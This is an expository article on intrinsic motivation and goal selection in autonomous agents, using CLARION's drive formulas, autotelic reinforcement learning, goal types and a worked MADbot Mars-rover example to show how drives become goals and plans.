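# Intrinsic Motivation and Goal Selection in Autonomous Agents

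## What does it mean for an agent to set its own goals?

An artificial agent is a program or robot that senses its situation and acts on it. Most pursue goals that a person or another program gives them. Research on intrinsic motivation and goal selection deals with agents that work out what to pursue from internal motivations their designers give them, such as hunger, curiosity or safety. The field borrows from psychology, robotics, machine learning and the study of animal behaviour, whose researchers often use the same words differently.

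A battery-powered robot that cleans floors could be told by its owner every evening at nine to go to its charging station, and then plan a route and go. Another version of the robot could do the same without being told. A program inside it tracks the battery, and a number representing the energy shortage rises during the evening until the robot interrupts its cleaning to go and charge. On a normal evening, an observer could not tell the two robots apart. But if the battery runs low at four in the afternoon, the commanded robot keeps cleaning until it runs out of power, while the other goes to charge.

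Both robots have an *agent architecture*, the arrangement of an agent's components (sensors, a map, a planner, motor control) and the routes information takes between them. The self-charging robot's architecture has extra parts. Its *motivation* is a standing concern with its energy supply, which designers usually call hunger. Its *drive* is a variable that measures how strong the motivation is at the moment, close to zero after a night on the charger and high when the battery is nearly flat. Its *goal* is a state it tries to bring about, in this case being at the charging station. A *command* is a goal that comes from outside the agent. *Reward* is a number that a learning system receives after it acts and uses to adjust its later behaviour. Neither robot needs reward, since a programmer could write either of them by hand.

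A drive changes what an agent does now, while a reward changes what it learns to do later. The two are easy to confuse because designers often compute a reward from the fall in a drive. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) describes a 1971 experiment that shows the difference. Hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When the experimenter tested them after they had eaten their fill, they ran more slowly at once, before they could learn that food was now worth less to them.

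Romero, Bellas and colleagues (2020), in *Motivation as a tool for designing lifelong learning robots*, give the drive a formula. They start from a *need*, an internal state that the robot seeks to reach or keep, and make the drive a function of the distance from it:

D = f(x − n)

Here x is the robot's present internal state, n is the state that satisfies the need, and f is a function that the designer picks. If the need is a full battery, the distance at half charge is 0.5, so a function that returns the distance gives a drive of 0.5, and one that squares it gives 0.25. At 90 per cent charge, the drives are 0.1 and 0.01, so a robot whose designer squares the distance hardly reacts to small shortages. In this scheme, a goal is a situation in the outside world that lowers a drive when the robot reaches it, such as being plugged into a wall socket. The designer can therefore specify the need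 without knowing what building the robot will work in, but the robot has to find out which situations there will satisfy it.

### Greed and the bank robbery

In the 1990s, the computer scientists Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno distinguished motivations from goals as part of a formal theory of what an agent is. *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines a goal as "a state of affairs to be achieved in the environment" and a motivation as any desire or preference that can lead an agent to generate or adopt goals. Their example of a motivation is greed, which isn't a state of affairs to be achieved but may give an agent a reason to adopt the goal of robbing a bank. *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998), which presents a later version of the theory, adds that greed produces this goal only "if other motivations permit".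 It also assigns each motivation a numerical strength, which the household robot's designer would call a drive. This strength may stay fixed or vary with the agent's condition, as hunger rises without food and falls after a meal.

Luck and d'Inverno use "agent" much more loosely than most people do. For them, an object becomes an agent when it serves somebody's goal. A cup on a desk is an object, but once a person pours coffee into it, it is that person's agent for storing coffee. A robot that rivets panels onto a hull is an agent in the same sense. Agents can get their goals from other agents, but the chain has to start with something that generates its own goals. Luck and d'Inverno call this an autonomous agent, and generating its own goals is all they mean by autonomy. They imagine a factory robot motivated by achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It ordinarily generates goals of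 fitting tyres to cars, but it generates a goal of recharging when its power runs low and a goal of pausing when it is close to overheating. By this test, a household robot that only follows commands is an agent but not an autonomous one, while a robot that generates its own goal of recharging is autonomous.

Many researchers use "autonomy" to mean how much an agent can do without help or intervention. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, distinguish this independence from the ability to generate goals. For example, a robot that cleans an empty office for a month on an assigned schedule is very independent but generates no goals. A robot that generates the goal of being charged is autonomous in the second sense even if it needs a person to plug it in. Luck and colleagues acknowledge that independence has a practical advantage, since it comes in degrees and an engineer can measure and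 adjust it. Under their own notion of autonomy, an agent either generates goals or does not, though they note in passing that this ignores possible degrees of goal generation.

Those degrees matter in practice. A robot vacuum cleaner might have a single rule, to return to its dock when its charge falls below 20 per cent. In Luck and d'Inverno's formal model, an agent generates goals by searching a repository of goals it already knows and choosing those that would best serve its motivations. The vacuum cleaner, with one drive and one stored goal, would barely count as generating its own goals. A robot that discovers it can charge from a socket behind the refrigerator in an unfamiliar house would count too. It seems more informative to ask whether the designer fixed the goal itself, a list of possible goals, or only the needs that goals must satisfy, as in the scheme of Romero and colleagues.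 In all of these cases somebody designed the drives, so some philosophers would deny that the goals are the agent's own. The same objection arises with language-model agents.

An agent that sets its own goals can still take orders. In Luck and d'Inverno's theory, an autonomous agent can adopt another's goal, but only when doing so benefits its own motivations. In Morignot and Hayes-Roth's *Why does an Agent Act* (1995), motivations both generate internal goals and control the choice between internal and external ones. Stoytchev and Arkin's *Incorporating Motivation in a Hybrid Robot Architecture* (2004) adds motivational drives to a mobile robot that must handle high-level human commands. A household robot designed this way could treat an instruction to clean the kitchen as one candidate goal and weigh it against its need to charge.

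### Two senses of "intrinsic"

In psychology, intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake. Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, whose definition most roboticists cite, contrast it with extrinsic motivation, where a person acts to get a separate outcome. In robotics and machine learning, writers have sometimes used "intrinsic" to mean only that the motivation is inside the agent. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, object to this usage: "Intrinsic is not a synonym of internal."

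They illustrate the point with a child who does homework thoroughly. If the child does it to escape punishment by the parents, the motivation is external and extrinsic. If the child does it because they believe it will lead to a dream job, the motivation is internal, since the cause lies inside the child, but still extrinsic, since the homework serves a separate end. If the child enjoys the mathematics as much as a video game, the motivation is both internal and intrinsic. The self-charging robot resembles the child with the dream job. Its reason for going to the charging station is internal, but the trip is only a means of getting energy.

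Doing something "for its own sake" is hard to program, and Oudeyer and Kaplan concede that a definition in terms of separate outcomes can become circular. They instead use a definition from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, in which a motivation is intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information, whatever the information is about. Surprise qualifies, because a program can compute the gap between what it predicted and what it sensed without knowing whether the sensor reports temperature, colour or the position of an arm. Hunger does not qualify, and Oudeyer and Kaplan name the search for food or water as a typical motivation that is not intrinsic. If an engineer swapped the wires of the battery gauge and the thermometer, a surprise-seeking robot could carry on as before, but a hungry robot would try to raise the room temperature because it would be reading the thermometer as its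 battery gauge.

Barto doubts that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards can be cleanly separated. Eating helps an animal survive directly, and exploration helps through a longer and less certain chain of causes, but evolution could have made both rewarding for the same reason. Barto therefore places rewards on a continuum from clearly extrinsic to clearly intrinsic. Oudeyer and Kaplan's test is still useful to an engineer, who has to know whether a motivation requires a particular sensor with a particular meaning. It works less well as a boundary for the subject, because a working robot has to balance curiosity against the need to keep its battery charged.

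This section is about *internal motivation* in the broad sense, meaning any source of goals inside the agent, including hunger and safety. *Knowledge-seeking motivation* is narrower. It covers curiosity, novelty-seeking and the urge to gain skill, but not hunger. An *intrinsic reward* is a learning signal computed from the agent's own state or experience rather than from its success at an assigned task.

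### Hawes's three problems

Hawes (2011) observes in *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* that many theories and systems deal with how to achieve a goal, but far fewer deal with where the goal should come from. Hawes analyses a scenario about a futuristic household robot and divides the missing work into three problems.

Encoding drives means deciding how to represent what the system needs. For the floor-cleaning robot, this could be one number for the shortage of charge and another for the time since it last cleaned each room. Goal generation means producing particular goals from those drives and the current situation. If the robot is low on charge and there is a working charging station in the hall, its energy drive yields the goal of being at that station. If someone has unplugged the station, the same drive should yield some other goal, perhaps being at the kitchen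 socket. Goal selection means determining which of the candidate goals to act on, for example when the battery is at 30 per cent, the kitchen floor is filthy and guests are due at six. A design can succeed at one of these and fail at another, as when a robot represents its shortage of charge accurately but has no way to generate a goal from it.

In *la VIDA*, Addison (2024) imagines Hawes's household robot in a situation where it has no assigned goals left to pursue. The robot, Alfred, loses its family during a sea voyage and ends up on an unfamiliar coast, undamaged and fully charged, with no garbage to collect, clothing to wash or floor to vacuum. A robot that only takes commands can do nothing sensible except shut down. Addison proposes instead a *goal reasoning* agent, which must at a minimum represent goals explicitly, formulate new ones when something triggers it to, and manage the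 ones it has. Requiring explicit goals excludes many learning systems, including some with strong internal motivations.

### Why a reward is not yet a goal

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step the learner observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many trials it adjusts its *policy*, the rule that links states to actions, to collect as much reward as possible in the long run. Designers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying each one by a discount factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes ten steps late counts for about 0.35. The household robot could learn to charge itself this way if its designer rewarded it whenever its energy drive fell. After running out of power enough times, it would learn to head for the station early enough.

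Barto argues that a reinforcement learning agent can generate its own rewards, even though textbook diagrams show the reward arriving from the environment. The learner in those diagrams is one component of a robot, and its "environment" includes the rest of the robot, so the part that computes the reward can be inside the robot too. The mathematics is the same wherever the reward comes from, so intrinsic rewards need no special learning algorithm.

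Rewards do not supply an agent with goals. Suppose a robot has been trained with rewards to dock at its charging station every night. It need not have any internal representation of being at the station. Its policy maps a low battery and a position in the hall to a turn of the wheels, then does the same at the next position. During training, the reward function scored each move after the robot made it, and the learner saw only the scores, never the function. If the owner wanted the robot to use the kitchen socket instead, the policy would have no input for that request, so someone would have to change the reward and train the robot again.

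Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal as a compact representation of the thing to be achieved, paired with a function that measures progress towards it. For the robot, the representation might be the coordinates of the charging station, and the function might return 1 when the robot touches the contacts and 0 otherwise. The policy takes the goal as an input along with the state, so the same trained robot can head for the hall or the kitchen depending on which coordinates it is given. By this definition, a robot that earns reward for surprising experiences has no goals. Luck and d'Inverno allow a goal to be implicit in the design of a machine's hardware or software, so the trained docking robot would have a goal under their definition. For goal selection, the stricter definition is better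 because a system can compare two candidate goals only if it represents both.

Representing goals explicitly is still not enough to make an agent autotelic. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "end", and Colas and colleagues reserve it for agents that represent, generate, pursue and master their own goals. Agents that follow instructions in ordinary language represent goals, but *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) does not count them as autotelic because they do not set those goals themselves. Engineers usually write both the list of goals and the reward for each. According to Colas and colleagues, a designer can often convert such a system by moving the process that generates goals inside the agent. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes the result as an agent with its own reward function and its own mechanism for drawing a goal from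 the space of possible ones. The self-charging household robot, if a programmer wrote its charging routine by hand, meets only part of the definition, because it generates a goal and acts on it but never practises docking to get better at it.

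## What kinds of motivation have been proposed?

Psychologists and engineers have proposed many internal motivations. Their lists overlap and often use different names for similar things. One way to sort the motivations is by what satisfies them. Hunger subsides when a bodily variable returns to its *set point*, the value the agent tries to keep it near. New knowledge or skill satisfies curiosity. The absence of danger satisfies a safety motivation, which concerns the agent's own safety, not that of the people around it. Contact with others or standing among them satisfies social motivations.

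The examples in the table come from CLARION, a computer model of the human mind that the cognitive scientist Ron Sun has developed with colleagues.

| What satisfies the motivation | Examples from CLARION | A goal it could give a household robot |
|---|---|---|
| A bodily variable returning to its set point | food, water, sleep | being at the charging station |
| New knowledge or skill | curiosity | having a map of the attic |
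| Absence of danger | avoiding physical danger | being away from the top of the stairs |
| Social standing or contact | dominance and power, affiliation and belongingness | being in the room where the family is |

At least two of CLARION's 17 basic drives fit none of these rows: reproduction and conservation, the urge to preserve things and keep them in order. *Motivation, Microdrives and Microgoals in Mockingbird* (Lynch, 2014) lists all 17.

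Engineers often distinguish motivations based on knowledge, which reward an agent for modelling its surroundings better, from motivations based on competence, which reward it for getting better at doing something. For example, a robot might learn to predict exactly how a door swings without being able to open it. A motivation based on knowledge would then stop rewarding it, but one based on competence would still reward it for getting better at using the handle. Khan, Kasmarik and Barlow (2018) draw this distinction in *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms*. They also distinguish individual from social motivation, though they found only a few studies that give motivations to groups of agents.

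### CLARION's drives

CLARION is a *cognitive architecture*. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) reports that most surveys use this term for a blueprint for intelligence. More precisely, it is a proposal about what a mind represents and how it processes those representations. CLARION has subsystems for action, for reasoning and memory, and for motivation, plus a *metacognitive* subsystem that regulates the others. In the motivational subsystem, neural networks at the lower level compute the drives, and the upper level holds goals as explicit symbols. The agent can therefore reason about its goal of finding food, but it has no direct access to the process that made it hungry.

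In *Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture*, Sun (2009) divides the drives in CLARION into three groups. *Low-level primary drives*, such as food, water and sleep, mostly concern physiological needs. *High-level primary drives* are mostly social and include affiliation, dominance, fairness and honour, which is the drive to follow social norms. Sun and colleagues regard all the primary drives as more or less innate. The agent acquires *derived drives* while satisfying the primary ones. Wilson, Helie and Sun, in *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, name conditioning and instruction as two ways this happens. Someone who needs money to eat may come to want money even when well fed, and a robot told by its owner to keep the hall clear may acquire its own drive to do so.

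Lynch counts six low-level and eleven high-level primary drives. Curiosity is one of the high-level drives, presumably because it isn't physiological, although it isn't obviously social either. MicroPsi, another cognitive architecture, puts cognitive needs in a separate class.

The number 17 is not firmly established. Wilson and colleagues cite evidence that the drives are largely uncorrelated in people, which is a reason to count them separately. But the psychologist Steven Reiss, whose work Sun drew on, counted 16 basic desires. Researchers who use CLARION also choose which drives matter in each simulation, so a successful simulation may support only one or two of them.

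Many architectures have no comparable list. *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (Yang, 2023) compares 18 architectures in a table and credits eight with some treatment of motivation. LIDA is not among the eight, though its designers propose that feelings and emotions, not built-in drives, should motivate an agent. According to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), they have not yet implemented that part of their model.

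### How strong is a drive?

Wilson and colleagues give a general formula for the strength of a drive in CLARION:

drive strength = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline

The deficit is what the agent lacks or, for a social drive, how inclined it is by temperament to want something. The stimulus is how relevant the current situation is to the drive, for example whether food is in sight. The gain is the weight the designer gives the drive, and the baseline is the drive's strength when the rest of the formula equals zero. *A "Rational" Framework for Self-Control* (Gomez and Sun, 2024) uses a simpler version, stimulus × deficit.

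Romero and colleagues calculate a drive from the agent's internal state alone, so a robot with a half-empty battery has the same drive to recharge in every room. In CLARION, seeing a charging station strengthens that drive. CLARION's approach matches a theory by the psychologist Frederick Toates, which Khan and colleagues summarise as multiplying an internal state, such as thirst, by an external incentive, such as available water.

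Multiplication has an awkward consequence. If there is no food in sight and nothing else brings food to mind, the stimulus is zero, and a starving agent with no baseline would have no drive to go and look. The formula that Wilson and colleagues give for the food drive avoids this:

food drive = 0.95 × max(0.30 × deficit, stimulus × deficit)

Suppose a household robot uses this formula for its battery and is down to 20 per cent charge, a deficit of 0.8. With no charging station in view, the stimulus is 0 and the drive is 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.8, or about 0.23. If the robot sees a station nearby and the stimulus rises to 0.9, the drive triples to 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.68, even though the battery level is the same.

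For physical danger, Wilson and colleagues replace the deficit with the agent's certainty and set the drive at 0.98 × stimulus × certainty, so it stays at zero until the agent perceives a threat. They set the affiliation drive at 0.50 × deficit × stimulus + 0.20, so an agent always has some drive to seek company.

### From drives to explicit goals

Several drives can be active at once, but a CLARION agent pursues only one goal at a time. The metacognitive subsystem gives each candidate goal a strength by adding up the contributions of all the drives:

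goal strength = sum over drives of (relevance of the drive to the goal × drive strength)

Suppose the charging station is right beside a staircase. If the stimulus for danger is 0.6 and the robot's certainty is 0.5, the danger drive is about 0.29. Going to the station would fully serve the energy drive (a relevance of 1) but do nothing about the danger, so that goal has a strength of 0.68. Backing away from the stairs would serve only the danger drive and has a strength of 0.29. A socket in the kitchen is farther away but safe. If its relevance is 0.7 for energy and 0.8 for danger, its strength is 0.7 × 0.68 + 0.8 × 0.29, or about 0.71. The kitchen is therefore the strongest goal by a small margin, although either drive alone would have favored a different one.

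Wilson and colleagues call this method "balance of interests". They prefer it to winner-take-all, in which the strongest drive alone determines the goal and the robot would head for the stairs. They also add a bonus to the current goal so that the agent doesn't keep changing its mind. Gomez and Sun leave the final choice partly to chance, using a formula called a Boltzmann distribution:

probability of a goal = e^(its strength / τ) ÷ sum of e^(strength / τ) over all the goals

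The temperature, τ, controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0.1, the robot would choose the kitchen about 57 per cent of the time, the station by the stairs 42 per cent and backing away 1 per cent. At higher temperatures, the three probabilities would be closer together.

Lynch planned a simpler rule for Mockingbird, a program based on CLARION that improvises music with a human performer. It has opposing drives for tension and relaxation, each with its own threshold. During a quiet passage, the drive for tension rises, and once it passes its threshold, such as 0.8, the program can adopt the goal of raising the tension. Playing tenser music then lowers that drive while the drive for relaxation rises. Lynch expected a low threshold for tension and a high one for relaxation to make the playing more aggressive, but was still building the program and had not tested this.

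Much of the evidence for CLARION comes from simulating experiments on people. Gomez and Sun, for example, simulated a 2007 study by Brandon Schmeichel in which some participants had to ignore distracting words while watching a video. These participants averaged 32.88 and 34.87 on two later memory tests, while the others averaged 34.68 and 38.32. Gomez and Sun describe these differences as not statistically significant. They propose that exerting self-control partly satisfies a drive for achievement, which leaves that drive weaker during the memory tests. Their simulated participants also did worse after exerting self-control, but Gomez and Sun had made the achievement deficit fall faster in that group, at a rate of 0.54 instead of 0.36. The simulation therefore shows only that a weakening drive could produce the result.

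In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024), Sun describes CLARION as well validated against psychological data. But *From Mimicry to True Intelligence* notes that CLARION's own published account describes its coverage of motivation as rudimentary. Reproducing people's memory scores is also weak evidence that the same drives would control a household robot well.

Some psychologists object to explaining behaviour this way. In *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher order behavior*, Murayama and Jach argue that motivation is not a single thing that causes a wide range of complex behaviour. They think people infer it from regularities in their own feelings and actions, and that psychologists should study the underlying mental computations. A reply, *Motivational constructs real causally powerful*, defends inferring thirst, fear or a need for competence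 from behaviour, much as biologists inferred genes. The objection weakens CLARION more as a theory of people than as a design for an agent, because the hunger drive in a CLARION agent's program is a number that anyone can change to see what the agent does.

### Four types of goal

The same motivation can lead an agent to form different kinds of goals. In *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types*, Dhakan and colleagues (2018) classify goals by whether the agent has to stay in a state, get closer to it, stay away from it or bring about a change. They wrote a reward function for each type, so that a robot that generates a goal also has a reward for learning it. The functions apply regardless of where the goal came from.

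Each function gives a reward σ when the robot meets a condition and a smaller reward φ otherwise. In the table, G is the goal, d is the distance between G and the robot's current state, d′ is that distance one step earlier, and ρ is the distance below which two states count as the same.

| Goal type | Condition for earning σ | Example from a robot's need for energy |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | d < ρ | keeping the battery nearly full |
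| Approach | d < d′, with G still more than ρ away | getting closer to the charging station |
| Avoidance | d > d′, and d′ > ρ | getting farther from a room without sockets |
| Achievement | the latest change in the robot's state is within ρ of G, which here is a change | going from unplugged to plugged in |

The need for energy can thus produce goals of all four types. Conversely, an avoidance goal can come from motivations other than safety. A robot might avoid the cellar because the damp could damage it, because it has nothing left to learn there, or because its owner is sleeping there and dislikes the noise.

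Dhakan and colleagues tested the functions on a simulated e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot, in a walled arena five metres square. An earlier program had let the robot wander at random, grouped similar states and made the centre of each group a goal. One goal was to move forward fast in a particular direction, and another was to stop for an obstacle in front. Dhakan and colleagues treated the same 12 states as maintenance, approach and avoidance goals in turn. For each goal, the robot learned by trial and error in ten separate runs of 25,000 steps, with a reward of 1 for meeting the condition and −1 otherwise.

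When the maintenance goal was to move backward at high speed, the robot earned a positive reward on an average of 888 steps per trial, but when the goal was to stop for an obstacle in front, it did so on only 3. The arena was so large that the robot was seldom near a wall at the right angle, so it had little chance to learn to stop there. When the same 12 states were used as approach goals, the robot earned a positive reward on 32 to 37 per cent of steps for every state, and the figures for avoidance goals were similar. Dhakan and colleagues conclude that approach and avoidance goals are easier to learn than maintenance goals.

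Those percentages do not measure success, because the robot could earn rewards for approaching a state without ever reaching it. One of the 12 states was apparently impossible, since it required a wall close to the robot's right and front-left sensors but not to the front-right sensor between them. The robot never maintained this state, yet it earned a positive reward for approaching it on 37 per cent of steps, more than for approaching the state of moving forward at high speed.

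Achievement goals were harder. Dhakan and colleagues judged 5 of 22 to be invalid, and the robot achieved only 8 of the other 17 even once. Some failures came from a mismatch between the goals and the robot's perception. One goal required a right turn of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, but the learning program recorded direction in steps of about 40 degrees and could not detect such a small turn. A program that generates goals therefore has to account for what the learner can perceive.

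Many tasks combine several types of goal. An assistant program that books a meeting has an achievement goal, but if people's schedules keep changing, it also has to maintain the booking. Dhakan and colleagues wrote rules that rewarded a robot in a maze for moving forward in the open and for turning when a wall was in the way. The robot learned to follow the walls and earned a positive reward on 67 per cent of steps. It didn't work out the rules for itself; Dhakan and colleagues leave that to future research.

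### Does curiosity wear off?

Clark Hull's drive theory explains behaviour as a response to bodily needs such as hunger, which eating reduces for a while. Some psychologists extended the theory by adding a drive to explore, but theorists disagree about whether exploring reduces curiosity in the same way. Khan and colleagues recount a 1950 experiment by Harry Harlow and colleagues in which monkeys tried to solve a complex puzzle without being rewarded. Robert White later criticised the idea of an exploration drive. Khan and colleagues agree with the main objection, that activities like exploring and puzzle-solving are not *homeostatic*, meaning that they do not serve to keep a bodily variable near a set point.

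Optimal-level theories take a middle position, holding that an animal gets bored with a level of complexity it is used to, takes an interest in something slightly more complex, and avoids anything far too complex. This resembles homeostasis, except that the animal regulates how challenging its surroundings are, while its knowledge keeps growing. A robot of this kind could lose its curiosity about one room but keep its general interest in exploring, and so be eager to explore a more complicated room.

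CLARION leaves open whether curiosity falls as an agent satisfies it. Wilson and colleagues define a drive broadly enough to include needs that behaviour does not reduce, although they also say that drives seek a moderate level of satisfaction. Gomez and Sun give a rule in which a deficit falls in proportion to the time an agent has spent satisfying the drive, and a designer could apply this rule to curiosity or not. Lynch suggests a drive for novelty in Mockingbird that builds while the music stays the same, until it prompts the program to play something new.

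The owner of a household robot would care whether its curiosity wears off. If it does, the robot might explore the attic for an hour and then go back to cleaning. Otherwise, it will want to explore just as much after ten hours, as long as there is still something to learn there, and only a stronger drive will get it to clean.

### Is safety a separate motivation?

CLARION treats avoiding danger as a primary drive, alongside food and water. Danger avoidance has the highest gain (0.98) of the four drives for which Wilson and colleagues give figures, but other drives can still outweigh it. The robot beside the stairs had an energy drive more than twice as strong as its danger drive, so under winner-take-all selection it would have taken the risk.

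Yang describes a different arrangement in *behaviour-based robotics*, which builds a robot's controller out of many simple behaviours running at the same time. This arrangement gives top priority to basic behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and charging the battery, without which the robot could not function normally. Safety and energy are therefore conditions for satisfying the other motivations.

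A robot with a separate safety drive and a robot that values safety only as a means to other things would both normally move out from under a shelf that is about to fall. Even with a full battery, nothing left to learn and no social needs, the second robot would normally have a reason to move, because almost any robot will need charging again. If it expected to need nothing later, it would have no reason to move, while the robot with the safety drive would still get out of the way.

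Conflicts between needs are more common. If the only charging station is at the top of the stairs, a robot that weighs safety against energy will risk the stairs once its battery is low enough. A robot that always prioritizes avoiding the stairs will stay away until its battery is flat, and then it can't satisfy any of its motivations.

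## How does a motivation become a goal and then a plan?

A robot needs goals that serve its drives before it can weigh those drives against each other, and it needs a plan before it can act on the winning goal. MADbot (Motivated And Goal Directed Robot) is an agent architecture that covers the whole process from drive to action. *Motivations for MADbot*, a December 2006 workshop paper by Coddington, illustrates it with an imaginary Mars rover. Ground control can contact such a rover only at intervals, so the rover has to find useful things to do in between.

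MADbot describes the rover's condition with *state variables*, such as its battery charge and the distance it has travelled. Each motivation monitors one or more of these variables. Each motivation also has a drive, which MADbot calls its value, and an importance, which is meant to settle conflicts with other motivations. When the value crosses a threshold, MADbot generates a goal.

The new goal goes first to a component for *goal arbitration*, which chooses among goals when there is too little time or energy for all of them. Coddington had not yet worked out how it would choose. The chosen goal then goes to a *planner*, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state to the goal. MADbot's planner, ADAPT-LPG, alters the rover's current plan to make room for the new goal. The rover carries out the altered plan one action at a time. After each action, MADbot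 checks whether the action succeeded and updates the state variables. This changes the values of the motivations, and the cycle begins again. People can also insert goals, which go through the same arbitration and planning.

The rover has six motivations:

| Motivation | What it monitors | When it reacts | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve-energy | battery charge | charge below 40 | goal of being recharged |
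| Acquire-data | time since the last panoramic image | time above 100 | goal of having a new panorama |
| Communicate-image-data | free storage | storage below 10 | goal of having sent the images to the lander |
| Relocalise | distance since the rover last fixed its position | distance above 60 | goal of having fixed its position again |
| Safety | whether actions succeed | an action fails | goal of reaching a safe state |
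| Replan | length of the plan and of the current action | a long action is under way and many more remain | a search for a better plan |

Unlike the other motivations, Replan produces no goal. It uses time that the rover would otherwise spend waiting for an action to finish.

The Safety motivation reacts when the rover fails to carry out an action, whatever the cause. It has no quantity that builds up gradually. The rover then enters a safe state, which may mean staying where it is and resetting some variables, turning the power off, or reporting that it is unavailable for further tasks. A rover with its wheels stuck in sand would therefore stop trying to drive. But Safety gives the rover no reason to avoid the sand beforehand, whereas CLARION's danger drive responds to threats the agent perceives. Coddington describes Safety but gives no example of it at work.

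### Ten actions on Mars

The rover's map has eight waypoints. The rover can recharge at waypoints 1 and 5 and fix its position at waypoint 3. A science team has asked for photographs of two objects, objective 2 and objective 3. The rover starts at waypoint 1 with 100 units of charge and 30 units of free storage.

The planner's first plan has eleven actions. The rover is to drive through waypoints 2, 3 and 5 to waypoint 4, calibrate its camera and photograph objective 2. It is then to calibrate again, drive back through waypoints 5 and 3 to waypoint 8, and photograph objective 3. Each action has a known cost. The first drive, for example, uses 8 units of charge, takes 16 units of time and adds 8 to the distance. A photograph uses 5 units of charge, 20 of time and 5 of storage. Adding up the published costs gives the rover's condition after each action:

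| Action | Charge left | Time since panorama | Free storage | Distance since position fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at waypoint 1 | 100 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Drive to waypoint 2 | 92 | 16 | 30 | 8 |
| Drive to waypoint 3 | 82 | 36 | 30 | 18 |
| Drive to waypoint 5 | 72 | 56 | 30 | 28 |
| Drive to waypoint 4 | 62 | 76 | 30 | 38 |
| Calibrate camera | 61 | 96 | 30 | 38 |
| Photograph objective 2 | 56 | **116** | 25 | 38 |
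| Take panorama | 51 | 0 | 20 | 38 |
| Calibrate camera | 50 | 20 | 20 | 38 |
| Drive to waypoint 5 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 48 |
| Drive to waypoint 3 | **30** | 60 | 20 | 58 |

Taking the first photograph increases the time since the last panorama from 96 to 116. This exceeds the threshold of 100, so the acquire-data motivation generates the goal of having a new panorama. The planner adds the panorama to the front of the remaining plan and leaves the rest unchanged. When the rover has taken the panorama, the time resets to zero.

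Three actions later, the charge drops to 30 and conserve-energy generates the goal of being recharged. One action earlier, the rover was at waypoint 5, which has a charging point, but it had exactly 40 units of charge and the threshold requires less than 40. It now has to use another 10 units to go back. The rover is at waypoint 3, where it could get a position fix, but it has travelled only 58 units since the last one. The drive back to the charger will take that distance past 60 and give it the goal of returning to waypoint 3.

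These thresholds don't depend on where the rover is. In CLARION, seeing a charging point strengthens the drive to recharge, which would have helped the rover. Coddington instead suggests raising the thresholds when the rover has many goals and a long plan, and lowering them when it is idle.

The science team's photographs remain the rover's main goals, and a motivation interrupts them only temporarily. After taking both photographs, the rover continues to charge, take panoramas and send images to the lander as long as its motivations keep crossing their thresholds.

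### Should the planner's model include the battery?

In the design behind this example, the planner models driving only as a change in the rover's location. It doesn't account for battery charge, so it can return a plan that the rover has too little charge to complete. Coddington also found that ADAPT-LPG often left a new goal until the end of the plan. If it did this with the recharging goal, the rover would go on to waypoint 8 and photograph objective 3. It would then have 15 units of charge, but returning to the charger through waypoint 3 takes 20. More cautious thresholds might prevent this, as might requiring the planner to deal with such goals first, but Coddington left both for later work.

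A second design moves the thresholds into the planner's model. Every action in the model has *preconditions*, which must hold before the rover can perform it. The precondition for driving now includes:

charge before the drive − charge the drive uses ≥ battery threshold

Similar conditions apply to the time since the last panorama and the distance since the last position fix. If the rover is at waypoint 5 with 40 units of charge, driving to waypoint 3 would leave it with 30, so the planner has to add a recharge at waypoint 5 before the drive. Nothing outside the planner has to generate a recharging goal, because the planner adds recharging as a step that makes another step possible.

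Coddington gave this version of the Mars problem to three planners. Metric-FF failed to find a plan, and LPG-td had found none after 30 minutes. Both found plans quickly when the model included only one or two of the motivations. SGPlan produced a plan that respected every threshold but contained unnecessary actions. It failed when Coddington removed the charging point at waypoint 5. With only one charging point, a rover would need a battery that holds more than 100 units.

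The second design has another drawback. If the science team sends no goals, the planner has nothing to plan for, so the rover never needs to drive or charge. It plans more carefully than the floor cleaner that only takes commands, but it still depends on people for its goals. Safety and Replan would still have to work outside the planner, since a planner cannot predict which actions will fail.

Coddington therefore proposes a hybrid. The planner's model should include the motivations concerning charge and position, because running out of charge would strand the rover and losing its position would leave it unable to act effectively. The motivations concerning panoramas and storage can keep generating goals from outside the planner, since a late panorama does little harm and a full storage device means at worst that the rover overwrites old images. These goals give the rover something to do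 when nobody has sent instructions. The proposal is sensible, but the paper doesn't test it. Its evidence is one worked example and some planner runs on a small map. MADbot has also controlled two real mobile robots, an Amigobot and a Pioneer, but Coddington gives no measurements of how they performed.

### Thrashing

Every action in the rover's plan changes at least two state variables. If MADbot replanned whenever one of them changed, it would replan after every action and might never get far with any plan. This constant replanning is called *thrashing*. Thresholds prevent most of it, and in the example ten actions led to only two new goals. But thresholds also make MADbot slower to react, as in the rover's trip past the charging point.

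A single threshold can also make an agent switch back and forth between two goals. Suppose a household robot seeks its charger when its battery is below 40 per cent and stops charging as soon as it is above that level. It would leave with 41 per cent and soon have to go back. MADbot's rover avoids this because recharging always fills its battery.

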